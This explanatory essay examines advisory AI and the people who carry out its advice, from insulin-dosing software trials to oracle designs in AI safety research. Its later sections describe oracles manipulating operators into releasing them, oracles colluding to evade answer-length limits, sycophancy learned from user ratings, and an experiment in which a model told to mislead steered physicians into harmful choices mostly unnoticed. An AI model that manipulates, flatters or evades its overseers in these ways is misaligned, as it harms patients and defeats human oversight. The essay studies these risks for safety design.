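# Advisory AI and the people who carry out its advice

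## AI that can only advise, and the people who act for it

An advisory system is an AI system whose outputs have effects only if a person acts on them. Hospitals use such systems to recommend drug doses, courts to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, and armed forces to propose targets. The software may be a simple formula, a model trained on millions of records or a general-purpose chatbot. The person who receives the advice, the *intermediary*, carries it out, changes it or rejects it. Institutions usually expect the intermediary both to get the advice carried out and to stop it when it is wrong. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that people could guard against far more powerful systems in the same way, if those systems were confined to answering questions as "oracles".

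### A dose of insulin

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar. Insulin lowers it, but too much lowers it dangerously far. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) tested a program called LOGIC-Insulin on 777 patients in Leuven, Hasselt and Amsterdam, while nurses dosed another 773 by local guidelines and their own judgement.

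A nurse draws arterial blood and an analyser measures the glucose. The program combines the reading with the patient's profile, earlier doses, steroids and nutrition, and displays an insulin dose and a time for the next blood test. The nurse must confirm the dose and may overrule it. A syringe pump delivers the insulin, which changes the patient's glucose, and the program receives the new reading from the next blood test.

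Patients in the software group spent a median 67% of the time in the target range, compared with 47% for patients whose nurses dosed them without the software. Severe low blood sugar was no more common in the software group, and deaths did not differ between the groups. The nurses followed more than 98% of the software's dosing advice.

Newer systems work in much the same way. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning adviser whose suggested doses physicians reviewed on their morning rounds. The physicians adopted 752 of 760. In *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* (Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 patients, a physician confirmed the total daily dose, and a nurse then received a suggestion after each finger-prick test and gave the injection. Nurses accepted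 99.5% of the suggestions for long-acting insulin but only about 85% of those for mealtime insulin. When staff changed a dose, they typically lowered it.

For some patients, an AI system does not need a person to carry out its advice. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) reviews trials of systems ranging from decision support to closed-loop control, in which a pump adjusts the insulin from sensor readings without waiting for a nurse. For these patients, keeping a nurse involved is a design decision, and someone should be able to explain the nurse's role.

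### The comparison with a control loop

The insulin chain is what engineers call a control loop. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the basic version, in which a controller sends control actions to a process, uses feedback to estimate the state of the process, and chooses the next action based on that estimate. (STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for finding ways a system can become unsafe.) Fuller diagrams add a sensor, which measures the process, and an actuator, which turns the controller's signal into a physical effect. Here the software is the controller and the patient's blood glucose is the process. The pump delivers the insulin, but only after the nurse acts, so for the software the nurse is the actuator. The nurse is also part of the sensor, because there is no reading until someone draws blood.

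The comparison is useful as a checklist because slides from IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, list the ways a control loop can fail: wrong input, a flawed algorithm, mistaken beliefs about the process, an actuator or sensor that works badly, and feedback that arrives late or never. All of these can happen on a ward. In the study by Aberer and colleagues, for instance, nurses took 722 of the 735 required glucose readings, so the feedback was missing 13 readings.

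The comparison between a nurse and an actuator breaks down over what counts as a fault. A valve that departs from its signal is defective, but a nurse who does so may have noticed that the patient's feeding tube has come out. Definitions for the same safety method from VTT, Finland's state research centre, allow for this. A controller may send commands to another controller as well as to a process, and a human controller has their own mental model and decision rules. Under these definitions, the nurse is a second controller in the actuator's place. Dubois and colleagues themselves call the bedside nurses the ultimate "controllers".

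The person who carries out an AI's advice has aims too. The dosing program LOGIC-Insulin called for about ten blood tests a day, where unaided nurses took eight, and a nurse with two or three patients has reason to care about the extra tests. Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, found that users of another dosing program overruled 59 of its 3,285 suggestions, choosing a lower rate in 54 of those cases. One of the main reasons was unease about the proposed rate. Nurses also have legal and professional duties to the patient, which can oblige them to refuse a suggestion.

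Control theorists have tried to model such an actuator mathematically. Inoue and Gupta (2018), in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, consider cases such as power grids, where people carry out the controller's requests but have private priorities that may conflict with the designer's. Their controller gives the person a set of acceptable actions to choose from. An insulin controller of this kind might calculate a rate of 2 units an hour and, with a tolerance of 10%, offer any rate from 1.8 to 2.2.

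Write $u$ for the rate the person picks, $P(u)$ for its effect on the process, $w$ for disturbances from elsewhere and $r$ for the target. The measured outcome is $y = P(u) + w$. The controller takes the error, $r - y$, and adds back the effect of the choice the person actually made:

$$r - y + P(u) = r - w$$

The person's choice has dropped out, so it cannot feed back through the loop and make the system oscillate. Inoue and Gupta prove that the whole system remains stable whatever the person picks from the set, if the process and the inner part of the controller are each stable on their own. A wider set reduces performance somewhat, but the designer can bound the loss in advance.

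The proof assumes that the controller has the right model of the process and knows what the person did, and that the person always stays inside the set. None of these assumptions is safe on a ward, where severe illness can quickly change a patient's response to insulin. The theorem also does not cover outright refusal, which is what makes a nurse a possible safeguard.

### Following too much and too little

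*Automation bias* means giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. It leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the system did not flag. Suppose a colleague has entered a patient's feeding rate at twice its true value, so the program recommends too much insulin. A nurse who gives that dose, though the feeding pump shows the true rate, makes an error of commission. If a patient turns sweaty and confused an hour before the next scheduled test, a nurse who waits for the test because the screen shows no warning makes an error of omission.

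*Over-reliance* is following advice that is wrong. It overlaps with automation bias but can occur without it. If nothing at the bedside suggested that the feeding entry was wrong, the nurse who gave the dose followed wrong advice but showed no automation bias. *Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right, as when a nurse halves a correct dose out of caution and the patient's glucose stays high all night. *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm* (2019), which studied a non-computerized dosing protocol on general wards, found that departures from the protocol preceded most episodes of low blood sugar and about half of those of high blood sugar. This is only weak evidence of harm from under-reliance, because staff may depart from a protocol most often with the patients who are hardest to control.

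*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative, typically after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. For example, a nurse might see the program misjudge one patient and then dose the next ten by hand, less accurately. Algorithm aversion is one of several causes of under-reliance.

Trials of insulin software usually report an adherence rate, which doesn't measure how well nurses catch wrong recommendations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a nurse rejects 20. Adherence is 98% whether the nurse rejected exactly the wrong ones or rejected 20 at random, in which case the nurse probably followed 19 or 20 of the wrong ones. Dubois and colleagues also report that nurses made 147 major overrides, meaning changes of at least one unit an hour, and that the investigators judged 14 of them justified. This is some evidence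 about the quality of the refusals, but it is still unknown how many of the recommendations that nurses followed were wrong.

Adherence also doesn't measure confidence in the advice. Among the nurses who answered the questionnaire from Amrein and colleagues, 31 of 33 in Graz rated the program's efficacy favourably, compared with 2 of 18 in Zurich, yet the two units did not differ significantly in how often they overruled it. Few Zurich nurses replied, so the gap in opinion may be smaller than it looks. People can follow advice they think little of, perhaps because a study protocol requires it or a superior expects it. Adherence also varies with people's position. In the home-care project reported in *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management* (2026), physicians set the starting dose without the software's recommendation in 8 of 9 cases, while nurses followed 295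 of its 308 later dose adjustments.

### Levels of automation, and the step between approval and veto

The standard scale for dividing work between people and computers has ten levels and comes from a 2000 paper by the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The last column below is an addition to their scale.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
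|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action follows |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action follows |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | No action follows |
| 4 | Recommends one | No action follows |
| 5 | Recommends one and carries it out on approval | No action follows |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
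| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Acts without reference to anyone | The action goes ahead |

The scale applies separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One system can therefore be at a different level for each function. In the Graz ward that Aberer and colleagues describe, the glucose meter sends readings automatically to the software, which calculates a dose but only recommends it, and the injection is entirely manual.

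Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a scale of degrees hides a difference in kind. A person's involvement is *constitutive* if the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. It is *corrective* if the process reaches a decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux call the constitutive person a gate and the corrective person a switch, and they place the break between levels 5 and 6. The same break appears in the five-level scale for weapons in Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). At level 3 a human must approve an attack, so a distracted operator delays it. At level 4 a human has a limited time to veto the attack, so it goes ahead if the operator is distracted.

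By this test the intermediary of an advisory system is a gate, but as Baum and Laux acknowledge, the answer depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the process. Their example of a corrective role is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The clinician is a switch with respect to the alerts, which the system produces on its own, but a gate with respect to treatment, because an alert does not itself treat the patient. If staff have stopped making their own rounds because they rely on the alarm, a patient can be harmed without anyone approving anything if the system fails to raise an alert. The claim that an advisory system has no effect unless a person acts therefore holds for its recommendations but much less well for its omissions.

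### How advice turns into action

A system can still be classed as level 4 or 5 when the person does almost nothing. Pre-filled orders are one way this can happen. Kristen Kulasa, in *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020*, reports that UC San Diego Health built its insulin infusion algorithm into the electronic medication record in 2017, and that other products put decision support inside standard order forms. Kulasa credits computer-guided infusion with better compliance and more time in the target range than paper protocols, so there are good reasons to do this. But when the form already contains the recommended dose, the person can accept it with a click and has to type, and perhaps explain, any change.

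Advice can also take effect by default unless someone stops it. This turns the human role from a gate, where nothing happens without approval, into a switch, where a person can only stop the action. Designers can make that change by adding a timer and leaving the rest of the screen as it was. A heavy workload can have nearly the same effect with no change to the software. A reviewer who must clear 600 cases in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, without breaks. Every case still needs the reviewer's approval, so the role is constitutive, but 48 seconds may not be enough to open the file.

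*When the Machine Starts to Act*, an essay about AI agents that can operate other software, offers four tests for when an output stops being advice and becomes an act: whether it has an effect beyond the system, whether the system chooses the means, whether the effect is hard to reverse, and whether anything of moral weight is at stake, such as a person's rights or an institution's resources. A pre-filled insulin order comes close to meeting all four. The program has chosen the dose, injected insulin can't be removed, and the patient's safety is at stake. The order is still advice only because someone has to click before it takes effect.

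### Two claims about the person in between

Institutions defend that click on the grounds that a person in between makes the system safer and keeps someone accountable.

The safety claim comes down to a comparison. Let $p$ be the share of advice that is wrong, $c$ the chance that the intermediary overrides wrong advice and $f$ the chance that they override right advice. Let $G$ be the average harm that a good override avoids and $L$ the average harm that a bad one does. Compared with carrying out all the advice automatically, the intermediary's overrides reduce harm only if

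$$p\,c\,G > (1-p)\,f\,L$$

In the LOGIC-Insulin trial, 14 major overrides were justified and 133 were not. If each of the 133 did some harm, the justified ones had to prevent, on average, more than nine times as much harm each for the overrides to do more good than harm overall. They may have, since a single severe episode of low blood sugar can outweigh many slightly wrong infusion rates, though nurses made only 2 of the 14 to avoid low blood sugar. The trial cannot show whether they did, because it compared nurses who had the software with nurses who did not, and no group of patients received the software's doses without a nurse. In any study without such a group, good results for a person and a system together are not evidence that the person's veto contributed to them.

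The accountability claim is less about outcomes. *When the Machine Starts to Act* locates responsibility in the interval between knowing and doing, when someone can hesitate and ask whether to act at all. That seems right when somebody does hesitate. But Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is a necessary cause of each decision without overseeing any of them. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone with the preparation and practical ability to monitor and intervene. They also warn that having the same person approve and oversee decisions invites automation bias, and suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. The legal requirements for treating a person as the one who decided are a separate matter.

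Evidence that a person approved each decision does not show that human oversight prevents errors, and the reverse is also true. If a nurse confirms every dose without reading it, the hospital can record who approved each one, but the nurse catches no errors. An analyst who reviews a month of overrides and gets the algorithm corrected may spare many patients a bad dose without approving any doses.

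## What the adviser aims at, and what happens when it aims wrong

The insulin programs and the nurses who used them had the same target, which was to keep blood glucose within a set range. Such a program can still recommend a wrong dose, but nothing in the software acts to keep the nurse from catching the mistake. An adviser can also have the wrong *aim*, meaning whatever quantity its training or instructions push its outputs to increase. The term doesn't imply wishes or awareness. The adviser's errors then tend to go in one direction, and a capable system may word its mistaken advice so that people accept it.

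### Oracles

AI safety researchers first studied this problem in hypothetical machines far more capable than any that existed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the *oracle*, an AI confined to answering questions, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They feared that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future, and confinement looked like a way to use its intelligence without giving it that power.

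Confinement can block every influence an oracle has on the world except its answers. People ask it questions because they intend to act on its answers, so those answers change what happens. If some answer would lead people to act in a way that raises the oracle's reward, an oracle good enough at maximising reward will find that answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, reduce the argument to a very small model. The oracle chooses one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but the model makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one eventually leads people to release the system, which brings it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward picks that output. It could work through feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail or answers whose effects add up to a release long after anyone has stopped thinking about the question.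 The model doesn't show that such an output exists, but if one does, even a perfect box doesn't prevent the release, because the output leaves through the channel that the operators left open on purpose.

Armstrong (2013) calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", while granting that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering and may become dependent on the machine. One argument for this is that an AI that can act can also talk, so it has every option an oracle has, and more. A harmful scheme that runs through an oracle needs at least one person to do something, which takes time and gives that person a chance to refuse. Operators can also add precautions that make no sense for a robot, such as a limit on the length of each answer.

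That argument is sound for a single machine if everything else stays the same. In practice, people may ask more of a system they believe is harmless, and check it less. So how much safer an oracle is than an AI that acts depends a good deal on what its readers do.

### The best plan and the most persuasive plan

Two advisers can share the same goal and differ in how they count the people who have to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Advanced nonagent*, describes an oracle that picks the plan with the best consequences on the assumption that people carry it out. It does not estimate whether they will, and does not try to make them. Call this a *conditional* adviser. A *strategic* adviser picks the output with the best consequences overall, including the output's effect on whether anyone obeys. If $U$ is the value of the outcome and $\pi$ is the plan, the two maximise different things:

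$$\text{conditional: } E[U \mid \text{output } \pi,\ \text{people carry out } \pi] \qquad \text{strategic: } E[U \mid \text{output } \pi]$$

Suppose an adviser can write one of three recommendations to a patient with high blood pressure, and the benefit is zero if the patient ignores it.

| What the adviser writes | Benefit if the patient follows it | Chance that the patient follows it | Expected benefit |
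|---|---|---|---|
| Take three drugs, with the side effects described | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Take one drug, with the side effects described | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Take three drugs, with the side effects left out | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The conditional adviser recommends three drugs. Its calculation assumes that the patient complies, so it gains nothing by leaving out the side effects, whereas the strategic adviser doesn't mention the side effects.

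If both advisers had to describe the side effects, though, the strategic adviser would do more good. It would recommend the single drug, which most patients would take, while the conditional adviser kept recommending a regimen that seven in ten would ignore. Good doctors also consider whether patients will follow their advice, and control theorists have worked out how to adjust advice to the rate at which people follow it. This becomes dangerous when the adviser can raise that rate by choosing what to tell people.

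Yudkowsky warns that merely treating a system's output as suggestions doesn't make the system a conditional adviser. If its internal calculation hasn't changed, the system acts on the world through its text, and its readers are part of the environment it optimises. It is also unclear whether designers can separate this kind of calculation from the kind a conditional adviser would use. In one of Yudkowsky's hypothetical failures, developers train a system only to repeat whatever earned high rewards, but the policies that training selects turn out to forecast consequences internally, where the developers don't see it.

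A conditional adviser can also do a lot of harm without persuading anyone. If its only goal is to lower a patient's blood pressure, it will openly recommend a regimen that leaves the patient too dizzy to walk.

### Training on approval

Chatbot developers write neither formula into their systems. They train a model on a lot of text and then adjust it towards answers that raters or users prefer. People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it or seen the result, so the rating measures how good the answer looked. An answer that looks good to someone who can check it usually is good. But when the rater can't check it, as with most medical advice to patients, training rewards agreement, confidence and polish along with whatever correctness the rater can see.

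This pushes a model towards the strategic adviser, and arguably towards something worse. The strategic adviser weights the chance that its advice will be accepted by the benefit that would follow. Approval ratings reward acceptance directly but reflect the benefit only as far as the rater can foresee it. A model can learn to please in this way without anything like a plan to persuade.

Researchers call the result *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*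 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments concerned personal conflicts, and a doctor choosing a drug may care more about being right than about hearing agreement. But a company that trains on users' ratings, or tracks which version they return to, has a reason to make its models flatter them.

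An adviser can also pick up a wrong aim from the text it is given, without being trained toward it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a controlled test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The drug was presumably a defensible choice in some cases, since the models often chose it without the advertisement. A physician who sees only the recommendation can't tell whether the advertisement caused it.

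### A forecast that helps to cause what it predicts

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome when that outcome depends on what people do. Forecasting can therefore be risky, even though it looks like the safest job to give an oracle because a forecast recommends nothing. Forecasting eclipses is safe because people can't affect them.

Take a bank that will fail with probability 10% if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a probability of failure $p$, some depositors take their money out, and the chance of failure becomes

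$$r = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

An accurate forecast has to allow for its own effect, so $p$ must equal $r$. Solving $p = 0.1 + 0.8p$ gives $p = 0.5$, so the only accurate forecast anyone can publish is 50%. Publishing it raises the bank's chance of failing from 10% to 50%.

A forecaster could arrive there without wishing to harm the bank. Suppose an agency publishes a 10% chance of failure for each bank in a large group of similar banks, and 18% of them fail. It corrects its model and publishes 18% the next year, and 24.4% fail. It corrects again, and about 29.5% fail. Each correction is reasonable given the evidence, and the failure rate climbs towards 50%.

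An oracle trained to maximise a score may do something else again. Forecasters often use a *proper scoring rule*, which is a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best mark by reporting their true belief. One such rule fines the forecaster the square of the error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. In the bank example the expected fine is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = 0.1 + 0.6p - 0.6p^2$$

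The accurate forecast, $p = 0.5$, gets the highest fine of any forecast, 0.25. The lowest fine is 0.1, at both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so the oracle does best by making the future easy to predict. If it publishes 0%, one such bank in ten fails, and if it publishes 100%, nine in ten do. Because the fine is the same for both, the rule gives the oracle no reason to prefer saving the bank. The rule guarantees honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

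### An oracle that earns its score only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the *counterfactual oracle* to remove the reward for influencing people. After the oracle writes its answer, a random process occasionally triggers an "erasure". In an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the event, compares the two and pays the oracle its score. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. If $E$ is the erasure, $I_E$ equals 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, and $S(F, o)$ is a proper score for the answer $o$ to a question about the quantity $F$, the reward is

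$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

The reward is zero whenever someone reads the oracle's answer, so the oracle cannot raise it by manipulating readers. It can raise the reward only by being right when the answer is erased unread, so its best answer is the expected value of $F$ given an erasure.

For the bank, that answer is 10%. Once people read it, the true chance of failure is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 18\%$. The published forecast is therefore eight percentage points too low, though it is correct for the world in which nobody saw it. Publishing it is much better public policy than publishing the accurate forecast, because it adds eight points of risk instead of forty. A regulator who reads it privately and shores up the bank before depositors hear anything might get the chance of failure below 10%.

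Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on a similar problem, predicting the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, when nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. When the public saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 in an erasure earned 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but levelled off above zero on the ones people read, as the design implies. A forecast that accounted for its own effect would have been 10.5 for the same company, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

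The guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot corrupt the automatic scoring system and the question is precise enough for a machine to settle. After an erasure, the operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world that the second had influenced.

Scoring also requires the event to happen while the answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody gives the treatment anyway during an erasure. On a hospital ward, hiding the advice means the nurses treat the patient as they would have without it, so the hospital sees the result of the recommended dose only if the nurses choose that dose themselves.

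Counterfactual oracles are much better suited to warnings. Suppose a system predicts that a patient's glucose will drop dangerously overnight, and a nurse reads the warning, feeds the patient and prevents the drop. Ordinary scoring would count the warning as a false alarm. A counterfactual oracle avoids this penalty because it is scored only on patients whose warnings nobody saw. It is therefore rewarded for predicting what would happen to a patient if nobody saw the warning, which is what the nurse needs to know. To score it, a hospital would have to withhold some warnings.

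Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the answers to a short list, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. A one-word answer leaves little room for persuasion. But people do read it, so it can still bring about what it predicts, as when investors buy shares in the company it names. It can also do harm by being wrong, for example by naming the wrong drug. Several such oracles may also get round the limit together. Two 5-bit answers, each harmless alone, could form a dangerous 10-bit message, unless the operators can settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second.

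### What it takes to reward an honest recommendation

A doctor choosing between two drugs wants a recommendation, and will see the result of only the drug the patient gets. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients like this one and drug B cures 10%. The doctor asks an adviser for the probability that each drug will work, gives the one with the higher forecast, and then scores that forecast against the result.

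One standard proper scoring rule scores a forecast at twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. An honest forecaster's expected score is that sum of squares. For drug A it is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and for drug B it is $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$. The adviser's expected score is higher if the doctor gives drug B, which nearly always fails, because failure is easy to predict. The adviser can cause this by reporting that drug A has a 5% chance of working. Nobody then takes drug A, so the false forecast is never tested.

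*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) recounts a 2010 proof by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all the actions alike gives the right incentives. Not knowing what the other actions would have led to also makes it harder to judge the decisions afterwards. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that, in a setting with two options, no score based only on the result of the chosen option can separate better-informed decision makers from worse-informed ones.

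The effects of treatment are hard to score, but scoring is easier when the answer does not depend on the action. A biopsy shows whether a lump is malignant whatever the doctor decided to do, so an ordinary proper score works for the diagnosis. *Beyond Self-Resolution* extends this to recommendations. If the outcome comes from outside and the advice can't affect it, a hospital can score the recommended action even when the doctor did something else.

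One way to test forecasts about actions that would otherwise not be taken is to choose at random now and then. If every action has some chance of being chosen, a false forecast about drug A will sometimes be tested on a real patient. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash showed in 2011 that honest forecasts about every action get a strictly higher reward than dishonest ones only if every action has such a chance. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for research grants, where a funder would support the project the oracle recommends and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for the difference between them. Random choice costs some money with grants, but with patients it means knowingly giving some of them the drug with the worse forecast.

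In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the assumption that the decision maker always follows the recommendation, and ask what the decision maker can still reward the adviser for. They propose giving or selling the adviser shares in the result. For example, a share might pay 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. An adviser who holds some shares expects 0.6 per share if the doctor gives drug A and 0.1 if the doctor gives drug B, so recommending drug A pays better.

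Selling the shares at a rising price also draws out the forecast. Suppose the adviser may buy any quantity $q$ at a total cost of $q^2/2$. Its expected profit with drug A is

$$0.6q - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

which is highest at $q = 0.6$. The quantity it buys reveals the chance of recovery. The profit at that point is 0.18, against 0.005 for the best purchase with drug B, so the adviser still does best by recommending drug A.

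Such a scheme also can't elicit more about the outcome than the expected value of the recommended action. Suppose the doctor counts recovery as 1, survival with a disability as 0.5 and death as 0. One drug leads to recovery in 50% of cases, disability in 20% and death in 30%. Another leads to recovery in 30%, disability in 60% and death in 10%. Both have an expected value of 0.6. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule always makes recommending the best action optimal for the adviser, it can't strictly reward the adviser for reporting which of those two sets of risks the patient faces. Any extra reward for accurate detail would give the adviser a reason to recommend whatever has predictable results. Yet a patient asked to consent would surely want to know whether the risk of death is 10% or 30%.

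Two assumptions limit how useful the result is to an intermediary. The first is that the doctor always follows the recommendation, so the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. If the doctor sometimes refuses, an adviser with a share in the outcome profits from persuading the doctor, and so has a reason to advise strategically again. The second is that the shares pay out on what matters. If they pay out on survival at 30 days because that is what the hospital records, the adviser has a stake in that measure, even if it misses other outcomes that matter.

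Other schemes change who gives the advice or what they stand to gain. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with an expert who has a stake in the decision, such as a surgeon whose income depends on operations. It designs payments that make it worthwhile for the expert to report true beliefs.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more predictors compete and rewards each one only for doing better than its rivals. The decision maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any predictor. An easily predicted drug now brings no advantage, because every predictor forecasts it well and their scores cancel. If one predictor reports 5% for drug A, a rival may report 60%. The doctor then gives drug A, and the predictor with the low forecast loses. The paper proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action, even without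 choosing at random.

All these schemes need someone to set the adviser's reward exactly. A designer can do that for a forecasting program with one narrow job. A doctor who reads advice from a chatbot trained on ratings has no control over its reward, and has to judge from the advice itself whether to trust it.

### Chess with dishonest advisers

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed a way to study that judgement. A player would get advice from a chess program much stronger than either player. The advice might be meant to make the player win or lose, and the player would know only the odds of each. The odds would be set so that ignoring all the advice was better than following all of it, so the player could gain only by telling good advice from bad.

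They point out that the harmful program would have to give mostly good advice, because obvious blunders would expose it. The helpful program would also have to be persuasive, because the strongest moves can look strange to a weaker player. It might have to suggest moves that look good as well as being good.

In 2023 a group of amateurs tried a version with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a weak player faced a computer, advised by three stronger players. The player knew that one adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make the player lose, but not which was which. The player won, but afterwards gave one of the dishonest advisers a 70% chance of being the honest one.

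The player had mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones. But late in the game, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, and the player refused, suspecting a trap. Meanwhile, one of the liars invented a danger to the player's queen to steer the player away from the move all three advisers thought was best. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie probably saved the game.

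The organisers ran only two games. In the first, the computer opponent played badly, and the liar whom the player trusted was still waiting for a good moment to strike when the game ended. This is far too little evidence to show that people can manage dishonest advisers, but the first game does show that someone can get a good result while trusting the wrong adviser.

### 225 physicians and a model told to mislead them

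For a much larger experiment, reported in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries and illnesses. The physicians made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymized cases in this field, with help from a conversational AI model.

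In a randomized experiment, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions without knowing it. One set instructed the model to steer the physician towards harmful options, and the other towards correct ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were which. The results cover 2,485 decision points at which the model had a target.

| Result | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
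|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in the rate of harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Greater experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

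With the misleading model, physicians avoided the harmful option at about half of the decision points, but chose the correct option in only about half of those cases. The remaining 26% of all decisions were neither harmful nor correct. A physician can therefore sense a problem, avoid the worst option and still treat the patient badly. Because few physicians were suspicious, a hospital that relied on its doctors to report a misbehaving system would have heard nothing unusual from three-quarters of those the system had led into harmful decisions.

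The researchers told the model to mislead, so the experiment measures what happens once an adviser has a harmful aim, not how often advisers have one. An advertisement or a habit of flattery sways a model less strongly and less consistently than such an instruction, and physicians might resist that influence more often, or notice it even less. But a model can be told to mislead without any exotic failure, because whoever deploys a chatbot can usually give it instructions that its users never see, and so can an intruder who gains the same access.

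The headline 47-point gap is also between two instructed models, one helpful and one misleading. Some of it may come from the helpful model preventing mistakes that physicians would have made unaided, so it does not measure how much worse the misleading model is than no model.

The physicians worked from written cases, which lack much of what protects a real patient. They saw no patient whose condition changed in a way that contradicted the advice, and no life depended on their answers, so some may have checked the advice less carefully than they would at work. But distractions and time pressure on real wards could also make physicians less careful.

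The physicians also had no colleague to ask. On a ward, a pharmacist might query the drug, or a nurse might refuse to give it. Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and the authority to decide cannot alone make conversational AI safe to use, which leaves open how much a second person would help. The chess player who misjudged the advisers could at least compare their conflicting suggestions. The physicians had only one adviser, so they had no second suggestion to compare when it misled them.

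## When clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice

An AI model can mislead doctors without being told to. Barrit and colleagues told their model to steer physicians towards harm, but models built to give correct answers also give wrong ones, often in the same confident prose. Doctors can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and whether they are better off with the model depends on how often they do each.

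### How accurate the advice has to be

Suppose a doctor reaches the right diagnosis with probability $u$ when working alone, $q_1$ after reading right advice and $q_0$ after reading wrong advice. If a share $a$ of the advice is right, the doctor's accuracy with the advice is $a q_1 + (1-a) q_0$. As long as right advice leads to better answers than wrong advice does, this is higher than $u$ only if

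$$a > \frac{u - q_0}{q_1 - q_0}$$

If a doctor is right 70% of the time alone, 85% of the time with right advice and 50% of the time with wrong advice, the break-even accuracy for the adviser is $0.20/0.35$, or about 57%. The adviser can be much less accurate than the doctor and still help, because the doctor rejects some of its mistakes. If the doctor copied every answer ($q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$), the adviser would have to be more than 70% accurate to help.

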